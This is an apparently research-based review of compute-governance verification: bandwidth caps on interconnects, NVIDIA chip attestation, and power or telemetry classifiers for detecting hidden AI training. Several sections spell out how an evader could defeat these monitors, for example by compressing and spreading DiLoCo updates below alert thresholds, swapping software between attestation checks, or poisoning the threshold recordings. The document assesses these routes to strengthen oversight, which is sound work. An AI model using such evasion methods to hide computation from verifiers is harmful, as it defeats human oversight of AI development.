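Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tried the idea on real hardware in July 2026. They rented two nodes, each with two NVIDIA A100 chips, connected by a 100-gigabit link. Software on each node counted the data that passed between the nodes and raised an alert if it exceeded 1 megabyte per second or 2 gigabytes in an hour.

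Ordinary training of two small language models produced 2 to 3 gigabytes of traffic per second between the nodes. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second, at least 200,000 times less. Image generation came much closer to the threshold, peaking at 700 kilobytes per second with one request every two seconds. A larger node would generate more images in the same time and could set off the alert while doing only permitted work, so a verifier would have to adjust the threshold to each node's size and purpose.

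Sarbakysh and Moskvin then used DiLoCo to simulate an evader. With 500 inner steps between exchanges, total traffic fell about a hundredfold, from over 10 terabytes to roughly 100 gigabytes. The monitor still flagged the run, because each exchange caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second.

This version was easy to catch because the nodes sent their updates in bursts. Streaming DiLoCo spreads the sending over the inner steps, and the software behind Covenant-72B shrinks a 16-bit update about 73-fold. The same compression would reduce 100 gigabytes to about 1.4 gigabytes. The ordinary run would have needed roughly an hour to send its 10 terabytes. Sending 1.4 gigabytes evenly over that hour would use only 0.4 megabytes per second and trigger neither alert. Nobody has tested this combination against the monitor, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that they tried only a basic form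 of DiLoCo.

Loading a model into the chips also breaks the bandwidth limit. At 1 megabit per second, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to arrive. Scher and Thiergart would therefore allow an occasional fast connection, perhaps once every 48 hours. An evader might use that connection to exchange updates. At 6.2 seconds per step, the copies of the model would train separately for about 28,000 steps at a time, whereas the longest gap between exchanges in the original DiLoCo experiments was 2,000 steps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading sends data in only one direction, so the verifier could keep the cap on outgoing data. They also suggest loading weights through a server that the verifier trusts, which would check the weights first.

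The prototype's monitor provides no security against a dishonest operator because it runs on the operator's own machines. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "trivially spoofable". It also reads the counters only every 15 seconds and ignores some network connections. Their protocol requires the operator to attest that the monitor covers every link and that nobody has altered the readings, ideally backed by secure hardware. An interconnect limit thus needs either physical inspection or its own attestation, although a trustworthy byte count is a more modest goal than trustworthy evidence of a computation.

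Four chips are also far fewer than in a production cluster, where a single model may occupy dozens of chips across many nodes. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not examine reinforcement learning, which consists mostly of inference, or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small fraction of the weights and so needs to send much less data.

### Why Rahman rejects bandwidth caps

Rahman's recommendation against bandwidth caps is about unregistered sites, so it doesn't contradict the case for interconnect limits. A verifier who doesn't know where the nodes are would have to slow down everyone's internet connection, and an evader with hundreds of thousands of dollars of hardware at each node can easily pay for a better connection. Inside a declared data centre, the verifier can cap bandwidth far below the speed of home broadband without affecting anybody else.

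Rahman's figures suggest that such a cap would make decentralised training much more expensive. In the simulator, the hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $31 million at 100 megabits per second, $119 million at 30, and $2.8 billion at 10. The prototype's threshold of 1 megabyte per second equals 8 megabits per second, slightly less than the slowest connection in this comparison.

The simulator probably overstates the jump in cost. At 10 megabits per second, its cheapest setup uses 3,082 nodes instead of 34 for the same amount of useful training, so each node contributes about a hundredth as much. Most of the money is spent on chips that are waiting for data. An operator could avoid part of this cost by compressing the data better or exchanging it less often, and Rahman writes that these methods keep DiLoCo workable at lower speeds.

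### How far would communication have to fall?

The sources measure traffic in different units, which hides how close some of the figures are. In megabits per second, they compare as follows:

| Traffic or limit | Megabits per second |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, pod of 128 H100s (Scher and Thiergart) | 1,050,000 |
| Link limit in the registration rule (Scher and colleagues) | 25,000 |
| Ordinary training in the prototype (Sarbakysh and Moskvin) | 16,000–24,000 |
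| Low-communication training, pod of 128 H100s (Scher and Thiergart) | 105 |
| Average upload per participant, Covenant-72B | 12 |
| Alert threshold in the prototype | 8 |
| Peak for image generation in the prototype | 5.6 |
| Cap suggested by Scher and Thiergart | 1 |
| Text inference, pod of 128 H100s (Scher and Thiergart) | 0.7 |
| Text inference in the prototype | 0.08 |

To train on chips outside declared facilities, the traffic only has to fit through an ordinary internet connection, and both Covenant-72B and Rahman's estimates indicate that it already can. Registration by size, satellite images and traffic monitoring can't reveal what a small node is doing, so there is already a case for evidence from the chips themselves, even though communication isn't yet negligible.

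Inside declared data centres, the safety margin depends on the bandwidth cap and the size of the pod. A Covenant-72B participant had about 18 H100-equivalents and uploaded 12 megabits per second, only one and a half times the prototype's threshold. A pod of 128 H100s would finish each round about seven times as fast and need about 85 megabits per second, close to Scher and Thiergart's estimate of 105. To train at full speed under their cap of 1 megabit per second, the small node would have to cut communication by a further factor of about 12, and the large pod by about 100. If the large pod cut it by a factor of 150, training would need no more bandwidth than text inference, and no cap could block training while allowing inference. Text compresses well, so a verifier could tighten the cap somewhat, but pods that generate images would need a looser one.

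An evader might achieve the hundredfold reduction just by waiting longer between exchanges. Scher and Thiergart assume 100 inner steps between exchanges, so the evader would need 10,000. By Rahman's formula for how longer intervals affect efficiency, this would lower efficiency only from about 90% to 80% for a model of 250 billion parameters. If that held in practice, a 1-megabit cap would be a weak deterrent. But the estimate extrapolates well beyond the intervals used in the DiLoCo experiments, and copies that train separately for so long may no longer average into a good model.

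Changes in how developers train could also undermine interconnect limits. Scher and Thiergart warn that inference to produce training data could become most of the cost of training, and reinforcement learning already works in a similar way. Most pods would then generate text and stay below the bandwidth cap, while a few update the weights. The generating pods would need new weights from time to time, and a verifier that controlled the loading could notice this. Between loads, their traffic would look like that of pods serving customers. Workload attestation would struggle to tell the two apart as well, because the chips perform the same forward passes in both cases. The verifier would therefore also need evidence of where the generated text went.

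## What can an AI chip attest today?

Some data-centre chips can already sign statements about themselves. NVIDIA introduced the feature with the H100 generation so that customers could rent a chip without its owner being able to read their data. A regulator could request these statements from the same chips without waiting for new hardware. The statements identify the chip and the software that started on it, but they don't show whether that software is training a model.

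### How remote attestation works

Attestation relies on two tools from cryptography, hash functions and digital signatures. A hash function turns any file into a short number. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same number. A digital signature uses a pair of keys. Only the holder of the secret key can sign, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

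*RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives standard names to the parties in attestation. The attester is the device, which produces evidence about itself. The verifier checks this evidence, and the relying party uses the result to decide, for example, whether to send the device confidential data. A regulator could be both verifier and relying party, or it could use a separate verification service. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the device, and someone has to publish reference values, the hashes that acceptable software should have.

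NVIDIA publishes few technical details, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of the process from experiments, driver code and patents. On an H100 it works roughly like this:

1. At the factory, NVIDIA burns a secret key into the chip's fuses. It also signs a certificate for the matching public key, which identifies the chip as genuine.
2. When the chip starts, code fixed in the hardware checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. The chip hashes each component. These hashes are called measurements.
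3. The chip combines its secret key with some of the measurements to derive a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
5. The chip returns a signed report containing the nonce and 64 measurement records.
6. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce. It also follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks NVIDIA's servers whether the company has revoked any of them.
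7. The verifier downloads the reference values for that version of the firmware and compares them with the measurements.

The nonce prevents an operator from saving a good report and replaying it after changing the firmware. The certificates prevent the operator from passing off a key they generated themselves as a chip's key. The verifier still has to trust the fused key, the fixed start-up code and NVIDIA's honesty. These are the root of trust, and an operator who could subvert any of them could forge reports.

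The same approach can cover software above the firmware. In an example from Birkholz and colleagues, code in read-only memory measures the program that loads the operating system, and that program then measures the core of the operating system. This could in turn measure an application. Each layer measures the next one before starting it, so an altered program has no chance to hide its own hash. The processor keeps the result in a register that software can extend but not overwrite:

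new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

Every value depends on all the earlier ones, so the final value matches only one sequence of components.

### What an NVIDIA report contains

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the statements that the company's verification software derives from a report. (GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of AI chip that NVIDIA makes.) They cover:

- the chip's model and unique identifier
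- the versions of its driver and firmware
- whether the measurements match the reference values
- whether secure boot is on and whether debugging functions are off
- whether the nonce, signatures and certificates are valid
- optionally, the chip's connections to the switches that link it to other chips.

None of these claims describes the chip's work, so a verifier can't use them to learn how many operations the chip has performed or whether any weights have changed.

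The list also covers less software than it appears to. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer reported that attestation still succeeded after they loaded a modified driver. A reply explained that the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the chip, not the driver itself, which runs on the computer's main processor.

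The main processor therefore has to attest too. NVIDIA's confidential computing, the protected mode for its AI chips, works only with a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the main processor. A TEE is a protected area that the machine's owner is not meant to read or alter. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both protect a confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor measures the software the virtual machine starts with and signs its own report. The AI chip exchanges encrypted data with the virtual machine and blocks the rest of the computer from its protected memory.

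*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to tie the two reports together. Software in the virtual machine collects the AI chips' reports and places them in a free field of the processor's report, which the processor then signs. The signed report covers the AI chips' firmware and the software that started the virtual machine. It covers the application only if whoever built the virtual machine set it up to do so.

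For the H100 generation, Hopper, NVIDIA supports eight chips and four switches in one confidential virtual machine and attests all of them. It leaves the links between the chips unencrypted to preserve speed. The next generation, Blackwell, also supports up to eight chips but encrypts those links. NVIDIA describes its newer Rubin platform as the first whose protected environment spans a whole rack. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues' treaty would leave unregistered, would need at least two virtual machines and two reports, and neither report would show that the machines were working on the same model.

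NVIDIA has also extended attestation to its network cards and switches, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. This could help enforce an interconnect limit, although the attestation reports cover only the equipment's identity and firmware, not the amount of traffic.

Other makers' AI chips are harder to assess. AMD's SEV-SNP is a well-established feature of its main processors, but it is less clear what its AI accelerators can attest. Google Cloud accepts attestation reports from NVIDIA's chips. For Google's own AI chips, TPUs, *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) notes that the company mentions protected environments in its design for private AI services. A further problem is that Google both designs and operates TPUs, so it would be vouching for its own hardware. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026),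 from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, notes that collusion is less likely when the maker and the cloud operator are separate companies.

### How much speed confidential computing costs

For *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same jobs on the same machine with confidential mode on and off. They work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports larger performance losses on an older chip.

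| Work | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference, eight B200 chips, tuned software | about 3% lower speed |
| Inference, four B200 chips, tuned software | about 1.5% lower speed |
| Inference, one B200 chip, standard software | 35–39% lower speed |
| Inference, one H100 chip, two models | 17.7% and 21.1% lower speed |
| Training, eight B200 chips | 11–13% more time per step |
| Training, eight B200 chips, 8-bit arithmetic | 24% more time per step |

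NVIDIA reports that Blackwell reaches up to 98% of normal inference speed, which agrees with the tuned results. Calculation on the chip is hardly any slower. The inference slowdown comes from encrypting instructions and data on their way in and out, and software can avoid much of it by sending fewer instructions and not waiting for each transfer. The training slowdown comes entirely from encrypting the traffic between chips, and Asad and Grunseid regard it as a hardware limit that software can't remove.

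Confidential mode also blocks the direct route between network card and AI chip that large clusters use to connect their machines. Data has to go through the main processor instead, over an encrypted channel that carries about 10 gigabytes per second. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this slows work that spans several machines. Confidential mode would probably slow ordinary training across a cluster, but it would hardly affect a node that trains over a 100-megabit internet connection, which is about 800 times slower than the encrypted channel. Requiring it would therefore be a smaller burden on a decentralised run than on a conventional one.

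### What does a software hash reveal about the work?

A hash identifies software. It says something about the computation only if the software can do just a few things.

Suppose a company runs all its inference servers from one fixed disk image. The image contains a stripped-down operating system, the chip's driver and a program that loads a model's weights, reads prompts, performs forward passes and returns text. A reviewer reads the source code and finds no backward pass, no function that changes weights and no way to start another program. The verifier then compares the hash in the attestation report with the hash of the reviewed image. If they match and the protections work as intended, the verifier knows the chip isn't training without monitoring its power draw or traffic. The weights can stay secret, because the program treats them as data and performs the same kind of computation whatever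 their values are. However, the hash doesn't show where the generated text goes.

This argument works only if the hash covers everything that affects the program's behaviour. According to Gloria Z, the security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasised incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI service. A setting that the operator can change without changing the hash might switch on a function that the reviewer assumed was off. The image also has to stay unchanged while it runs, so designers leave out remote login, command shells and tools for installing software. A flaw in the operating system could still let someone replace the program while it runs.

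Suppose the image contains Ubuntu (a general-purpose operating system), NVIDIA's drivers, the programming language Python, and PyTorch (a library for building and training neural networks). The user logs in after start-up and runs a script. The hash would be the same whether the script answers customers' questions or carries out DiLoCo rounds, because the processor finishes its measurements before the script starts. The verifier can therefore rule out a counterfeit chip or altered firmware, but can't tell whether the user is training a model.

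Hashing the script as well would help only if the script were as restricted as the inference program. A Python script can download more code while it runs, or take instructions from a file that looks like data. Researchers also change their scripts constantly, so the verifier would keep receiving hashes that match no reviewed code.

Patidar and colleagues describe a system close to this second example. Their company, Manifold Labs, runs a cloud platform called Targon that rents out machines belonging to anonymous hardware owners. Each machine starts from a standard Ubuntu image on an encrypted disk. A server releases the disk's key only if the measurements match the expected values, and each machine must attest again about every 72 minutes, with a fresh nonce. This gives customers good evidence that the hardware owner hasn't tampered with the system. Customers can then run many kinds of work,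 and the checks don't distinguish training from inference.

Confidential computing even makes the work harder to observe. On an ordinary rented machine, the owner could look into memory or use profiling tools, which record the individual operations that a chip performs. NVIDIA deliberately disables this recording in confidential mode, because it could reveal protected data. A developer who spread a hidden training run over many rented machines would therefore be safer from discovery by their owners if the machines used confidential mode. (Outside signals such as power draw would remain.)

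### Permitting only approved software

A regulator could avoid the second situation by requiring AI chips to run only software from an approved list. The list could include a training program that counts its own operations and writes the total to a log that the operator can't alter. Gloria Z suggests similar logging for inference programs.

The list has no effect unless a failed check has consequences. The Trusted Computing Group notes that attestation in general doesn't improve security if a verifier stores results that nobody reads. Targon enforces its checks by withholding the disk key, which works because the operator needs something the verifier controls. That isn't true of a developer who owns the chips, the software and the data. A regulator would need to control something such a developer needs, such as a licence or a key that the chip requires to work.

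Someone also has to review the code. The Trusted Computing Group considers it impossible to audit every piece of software, and suggests that vendors have each program audited once for all their customers. Vendors could also publish the programs they deploy in a transparency log, a public record that nobody can quietly change. An operator then couldn't secretly use a malicious version and erase the evidence, although the log doesn't guarantee that anyone inspects the program. A government reviewer would have a harder job than a commercial auditor, because the company that wrote the code may be trying to hide a training function in it.

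Reviewers read source code, but the chip's report contains a hash of the finished program. To connect the two, the reviewer needs a reproducible build, a process that always turns the same source code into an identical program. Gloria Z writes that this is not yet normal practice, since small details of the machine that builds the program often end up in it. Alternatively, a build service can sign a statement about the source code it used, but then the verifier has to trust that service as well.

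All this work must continue as the software is updated. Inference software changes so quickly that Asad and Grunseid used several versions of two programs in tests lasting only a few weeks. The changes that reduced their losses on a single chip from over 35% to under 1% were not yet standard in either program. If reviewers took months to approve such a change, operators would have to run much slower software in the meantime. Security fixes are even more urgent, and after each one the verifier should stop accepting the old version.

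Hardware changes can also make genuine chips fail attestation. NVIDIA permanently disables faulty memory channels in some H100-generation chips, which then work normally but produce different measurements. With older drivers, this caused genuine chips to fail. An automatic rule that shut down every failing chip would have punished honest operators. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a single wrong result could condemn hardware worth millions.

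Companies may object most to the loss of secrecy. The weights and the customers' prompts can remain private, but reviewers need to see the code, which may reveal the model's architecture and the techniques that make it fast. Gloria Z leaves open whether reviewers could judge the software properly if companies withheld those parts. A company might show its code to a domestic regulator under strict confidentiality, but rival states would find it much harder to share code with each other.

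Approved lists are a poor fit for research, because a university group or a start-up writes new code and needs the general Python environment. A regulator might want to exempt small users, but an exemption for up to 16 H100-equivalents would also cover every node in Rahman's simulated hidden runs.

Finally, a good report from one virtual machine doesn't show what the rest of the hardware is doing. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. If the operator diverts 1% of this capacity:

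10,000 × 10^15 × 0.01 = 10^17 FLOP per second

At that rate, the hidden share would reach the proposed treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 116 days, and the other 99% could produce flawless reports throughout. Operators may also be able to hide training between checks, since a nonce proves only that the report is fresh. With 72 minutes between checks, an operator could restart a machine with other software, complete two or three 20-minute rounds of low-communication training and restore the approved image before the next request. The verifier would have to watch for restarts or send its requests at unpredictable times.

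### What companies use attestation for in 2026

Attestation of AI chips is sold commercially, and companies mostly use it to protect data and models from whoever runs the hardware. NVIDIA advertises that its *Confidential AI Solutions* isolate models, training data and prompts, and promises that customers can move any model into the protected environment without changing their code. Because the code doesn't have to be adapted for attestation, the reports contain little information about the workload. Intel (2026) offers a service that checks a confidential virtual machine and its NVIDIA H100 or B200 chips together.

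These products assume that the customer is honest and the hardware's owner may not be. Compute governance has to consider a dishonest customer, or a company that is both customer and owner. The cryptography works in either case, but while a customer who wants privacy has reason to choose software that protects it, a developer hiding a training run has reason to choose software that reveals as little as possible.

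Private AI services for consumers are the closest commercial equivalent to an approved-software scheme. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have published designs in which a user's device checks what software a server runs before sending it a prompt. To make the check meaningful, companies have to let outsiders inspect the software or keep public logs of it. Gloria Z argues that an auditor could use the same procedure to check that a service follows safety rules, without seeing any prompts. The companies already have a commercial reason to solve some of the problems with builds and measurements, so a regulator wouldn't have to start from nothing. But they offer these checks for particular inference services, where the software is fairly stable and the company wants outsiders to believe its claims. They have no similar commercial reason to open up the machines they train models on.

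## Can training be recognised from a chip's power draw and other signals?

Physical signals can provide some of the evidence missing from a chip's signed reports, because training and inference use the chip's arithmetic units and memory in different patterns. In experiments published in 2026, researchers used power draw and similar readings to distinguish training from other work with 97–98% accuracy. Some disguised runs were much harder to detect, and even a small error rate produces many false alarms when a verifier checks many chips.

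### Why training leaves a physical trace

Training on a piece of text takes roughly three times as much energy as running inference on it, because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that no disguise can remove this extra energy use. A developer can only spread it over a longer period or do less training.

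A verifier usually doesn't know how much text a chip has processed, and a busy inference chip can work as hard as one that is training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 difficult cases on an H100, none of which trained a model, and calculated how many operations each performed per byte of memory traffic. About 35% fell within the range for training. A verifier therefore can't rely on a single measure of how hard the chip is working and has to look at how the signals change over time.

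The weight update is the most distinctive part of the training cycle, and inference has no such phase. For every weight, the chip fetches a few numbers from memory, performs a handful of operations on them and writes the results back. The arithmetic units spend most of this phase waiting for memory, so the chip draws less power. Measurements in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) show that the update usually appears as a brief, deep dip in the current flowing into the chip.

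Chips that train together compute and then exchange gradients at every step, so their power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, cite measurements in which power fell by about 30% during each exchange, roughly once a second. They found that on a chip training alone, the training cycle changed a draw of about 370 watts by only a few watts.

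All this matters for decentralised training because low-communication methods leave the training step itself unchanged. With 500 inner steps between exchanges, a DiLoCo node performs 500 backward passes and 500 weight updates before it sends anything. A test that looks at the chip doesn't depend on network traffic, so an evader gains nothing against it by compressing updates further or sending them less often. It could even work on nodes that never communicate until the end of the run. (It would miss most of the chips in reinforcement learning, which run only inference.)

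### Readings from the chip's own sensors

NVIDIA's chips constantly report readings of their own state, called telemetry. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these signals once a second: power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, and the data sent and received over the chip's connection to the rest of the computer. None of them reveals the model's weights or training data. Reading them doesn't noticeably slow the chip, whereas an earlier method based on a profiling tool added 1,200–5,300% to the running time.

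The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop card to the B200. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 disguised ones, and 352 were inference. The other 185 were recordings of idle chips or of other work, such as video rendering, cryptocurrency mining and scientific simulation. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. It used 166 statistics from each 30-second window, such as how much the power varied and whether it rose and fell at regular intervals.

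The classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy on runs not used to fit it, and accuracy was almost the same with five-second windows. When fitted to data from eight chip models and tested on a ninth, it was at least 99.4% accurate. But classifiers fitted to a single consumer card often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to disguise training, using 20 families of disguise, and refitting the classifier to catch them. Before refitting, some disguises worked very well, and one escaped detection completely. Once the fitting data included examples of a disguise, the classifier caught it every time.

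The more useful test is against a disguise that the verifier hasn't anticipated. Rahman and Tajdari simulated this by leaving out one family of disguises at a time and fitting the classifier to the rest. It detected 92.2% of the unseen disguises on average, but less than 90% in five families. In the last round, the evader could study an earlier version of the classifier. The classifier detected 43% of one family designed this way and 87% of the other. Rahman and Tajdari compare this round to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. But a developer wouldn't need to steal it if the regulator published it for others to test, as they did with theirs.

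Disguises were least effective when several chips trained together. The classifier caught 99.6–100% of runs in the four multi-chip families, even when it had not seen the family before. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this to the traffic between chips in a node. None of the nine signals directly measures the fast links that carry this traffic, so the classifier presumably relied on indirect effects. The high detection rate is encouraging for finding hidden training, because a useful node in a large run needs several chips to hold its copy of the model.

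### What the hardware must guarantee

If a customer rents chips in a cloud, the cloud provider can read the telemetry itself. It could then check whether a customer is training a model, which would help against developers who split a run among several providers. An operator who owns the chips also controls the software that reads the sensors, and could report whatever numbers it likes. For this case, Rahman and Tajdari's result assumes three hardware guarantees:

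1. **Untampered readings.** The monitoring program must get its values from a source that the operator can't alter.
2. **An authenticated channel.** The hardware must sign the readings on their way to the verifier, so that nobody can replace them or replay old ones.
3. **Attested monitoring software.** The verifier must be able to check that the operator hasn't swapped the classifier for one that labels everything as inference.

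Current chips don't provide all of this. NVIDIA's attestation reports don't include these readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the H100 has no protected log of its use, and that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters. The 98.2% therefore assumes that the verifier has genuine readings, which it may not be able to get from a dishonest owner.

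A meter outside the computer can expose some false readings. Rahman and Tajdari put a smart plug on one desktop machine during 49 of their workloads. For ordinary work, the power measured at the wall rose and fell closely with the power the chip reported. Several disguises made the rest of the computer work much harder, raising its power draw from about 70–80 watts to 180–230. The plug showed this increase, which was missing from the chip's telemetry.

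### Measuring from outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a coil around the power cables of an NVIDIA H200, instead of using the chip's own sensors, and measured changes in the current 10 million times a second. The verifier owns this probe, even if the operator controls everything that runs on the chip.

The study used 930 five-second recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters and 25 kinds of non-AI computation. A random forest sorted these into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on language models left out of the fitting data. Accuracy was still about 95% at 1/256 of the original sampling rate, so a much simpler instrument might be enough.

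Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. When the disguise being tested was left out of the fitting data, the classifier caught at least 99% of the recordings for each of three disguises, but only 48–88% for the fourth. They then added a rule to detect the dip caused by the weight update, which raised detection of the fourth disguise to 98–100%.

That improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers designed the rule after seeing which disguise was getting through. An evader who knew about the rule could try to get around it. The researchers also set the rule's threshold so that it would produce no extra false alarms on their own recordings of honest work, which guaranteed that result.

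The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69% in the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp give figures, so an evader would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish in the same time. Rahman's simulated run of 10^25 FLOP needs about $31 million of hardware. The same penalty would raise that to roughly $43–101 million, before any extra losses from adding nodes. A determined state could afford this. However, the disguise that was hardest to detect also restricts how much training can change a model, which makes it more suitable for adapting an existing model than for building a new one.

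An outside probe also has practical drawbacks. The verifier needs physical access to every machine and has to protect the probe from tampering. Operators may also worry that the probe could expose their secrets, because researchers have used similar physical signals to recover the structure and weights of models and even users' text.

Monfared and colleagues looked for a method that needs neither trusted sensors nor physical access. The verifier sends the chip a puzzle and measures how long the answer takes. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer comes late. They tested several kinds of puzzle on two NVIDIA chips, the H100 and the older, smaller T4. Some puzzles mainly load the units that multiply matrices, while others load the general-purpose units or the memory.

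The memory test filled 60 of the H100's 80 gigabytes with random data and, at unpredictable times, required a calculation that used the data. The answer took more than 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's main memory instead of the chip's own. A language model with 72 billion parameters needed so much memory that it pushed part of the data out, which caused a detectable delay.

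These puzzles show how busy a chip is, but not what it is doing. The language models in the experiments ran inference, and Monfared and colleagues did not try to distinguish it from training. They also left the false-alarm and miss rates for later work. The method might suit a chip that its owner claims is idle, since a chip holding 60 gigabytes of the verifier's data has little room for a large model. On a chip in legitimate use, the memory test takes up memory the owner needs, and the other puzzles slow the work and use more power.

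Kimpson and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much hidden computation a given power trace allows, in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026). They describe the limit as weak against an operator who tries to cheat.

### Checking against declared work

Classifiers like these need examples of training, preferably including training disguised in the ways an evader will use. Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative, which Kimpson (2026) calls a signature check in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. The operator declares what its chips will do, and the verifier records the chips doing that work and later flags anything that differs from the recordings. An evader then has to imitate a particular permitted job, which is harder than making training look like something else.

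Kimpson tested this on one H200 with a current probe, using 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was idling and the two phases of inference, prefill (reading the prompt) and decode (generating the answer). Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of this work and used it to score how unusual each five-second window was. Kimpson then set the alarm threshold at a score that only 5% of windows exceeded in further recordings of declared work. To avoid reacting to single odd windows, the monitor raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows were above the threshold.

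The check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows with hidden training, across five disguises, although the data used to fit it contained no training. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid episodes of training within declared inference. The 188 episodes that counted towards the result lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes. The monitor detected all of them, typically three seconds after the first training step began.

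It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, including when the alarm occurred. Only about 28 minutes were inference. It raised no false alarms in that time, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of up to about six an hour.

The method depends heavily on the quality of the recordings. If the verifier doesn't record some of the declared work, the monitor raises false alarms whenever the chip does that work. In one test without recordings of idling, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the idle time. These false alarms are a nuisance, but the verifier will notice them.

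The other failure gives no warning. It can happen if the operator manages to run some training during the recordings used to set the threshold. Training windows have high scores, so they raise the threshold. Since the threshold lets 5% of the recorded windows exceed it, training in only about 5% of them is enough to raise it to the level of training. In Kimpson's test, this reduced detection of one hidden run to zero without causing any extra alarms on permitted work. An honest mistake can have the same effect. When Kimpson used idle recordings to set the threshold but left them out of the model, the monitor missed all 188 episodes.

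A verifier can test for this by running known training on the chip and checking whether the monitor flags it. In the case with the idle recordings, the monitor flagged only 0.17% of training windows, so the fault was obvious. But when training had contaminated the threshold, the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training while missing the disguised run. The test therefore has to include training that is well disguised as permitted work.

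An alarm from a signature check also means only that the work was undeclared. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time on undeclared non-AI work. Signature checks are therefore much better suited to an agreement under which operators declare everything in advance, such as one for a fixed inference service, than to a research group or cloud provider whose work keeps changing. Reference recordings made in one session also become unreliable on other days. In a small side experiment, a check against such a recording flagged 29% of the same kind of inference when it ran on other days.

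Classifiers have trouble with unfamiliar permitted work too. Kimpson fitted Gargiulo and Kulp's method to the data they had published, then applied it to the new recordings. When the fitting data included disguised examples, the classifier flagged every prefill window as training. Without them, it flagged only 2.4% but missed one of the hidden runs completely. Differences in the recording equipment may explain part of this, but both sets of recordings came from the same model of chip. It is therefore doubtful that a verifier could fit a classifier in one place and rely on it everywhere.

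### How many alarms would be false?

In Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, 97.4% of the windows that the classifier flagged as training were training. That share depends on how common training was in the data, and 62% of the runs were training. A verifier looking for hidden training would probably face a much lower proportion of training runs.

Suppose the verifier checks 100,000 chips, of which 100 are training covertly and the rest are doing permitted work other than training. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the classifier flagged 98.90% of the training windows (its recall) and 3.06% of the others (its false-positive rate). For one 30-second check of every chip, this gives:

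hits = 100 × 0.9890 ≈ 99

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 3,057

Only about one in 32 alarms (3%) would be genuine. A verifier can adjust the classifier's threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more training.

Checking again helps if the errors are independent, so that a false alarm in one window says nothing about the next. The verifier could then investigate only the chips that the classifier flags several times in a row:

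| Flags required in a row | Covert chips found | False alarms | Share of alarms that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 3,057 | 3% |
| 2 | 98 | 94 | 51% |
| 3 | 97 | 3 | 97% |

These figures are for a single round of checks. A day contains 2,880 windows of 30 seconds, and each one is another chance to flag an honestly used chip by mistake. Even requiring three flags in a row would produce around 8,000 false alarms a day. Counting flags over the whole day would work better. An honestly used chip would be flagged about 88 times, while a disguised run that the classifier flagged in only 43% of windows would be flagged more than 1,200 times. If errors are independent, even the most successful disguise in the study would be easy to detect.

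In practice, a classifier's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a chip often does the same job for hours. If the classifier mistakes prefill for training, as happened in Kimpson's comparison, it will keep flagging a chip that processes prompts all day. A disguise that works in one window may likewise work in all of them. More checks can't correct these repeated errors, so the verifier would have to improve the classifier or find a different kind of evidence.

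Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated repeated readings from an electricity meter for a whole data centre. Their method looks for the regular cycle of computing and exchanging gradients, and tracks it as its speed drifts. In five-minute recordings, it detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of the recordings without a large training run. The meter needs to take only two readings a second. Using one meter per site instead of one sensor per chip also means fewer tests that can go wrong.

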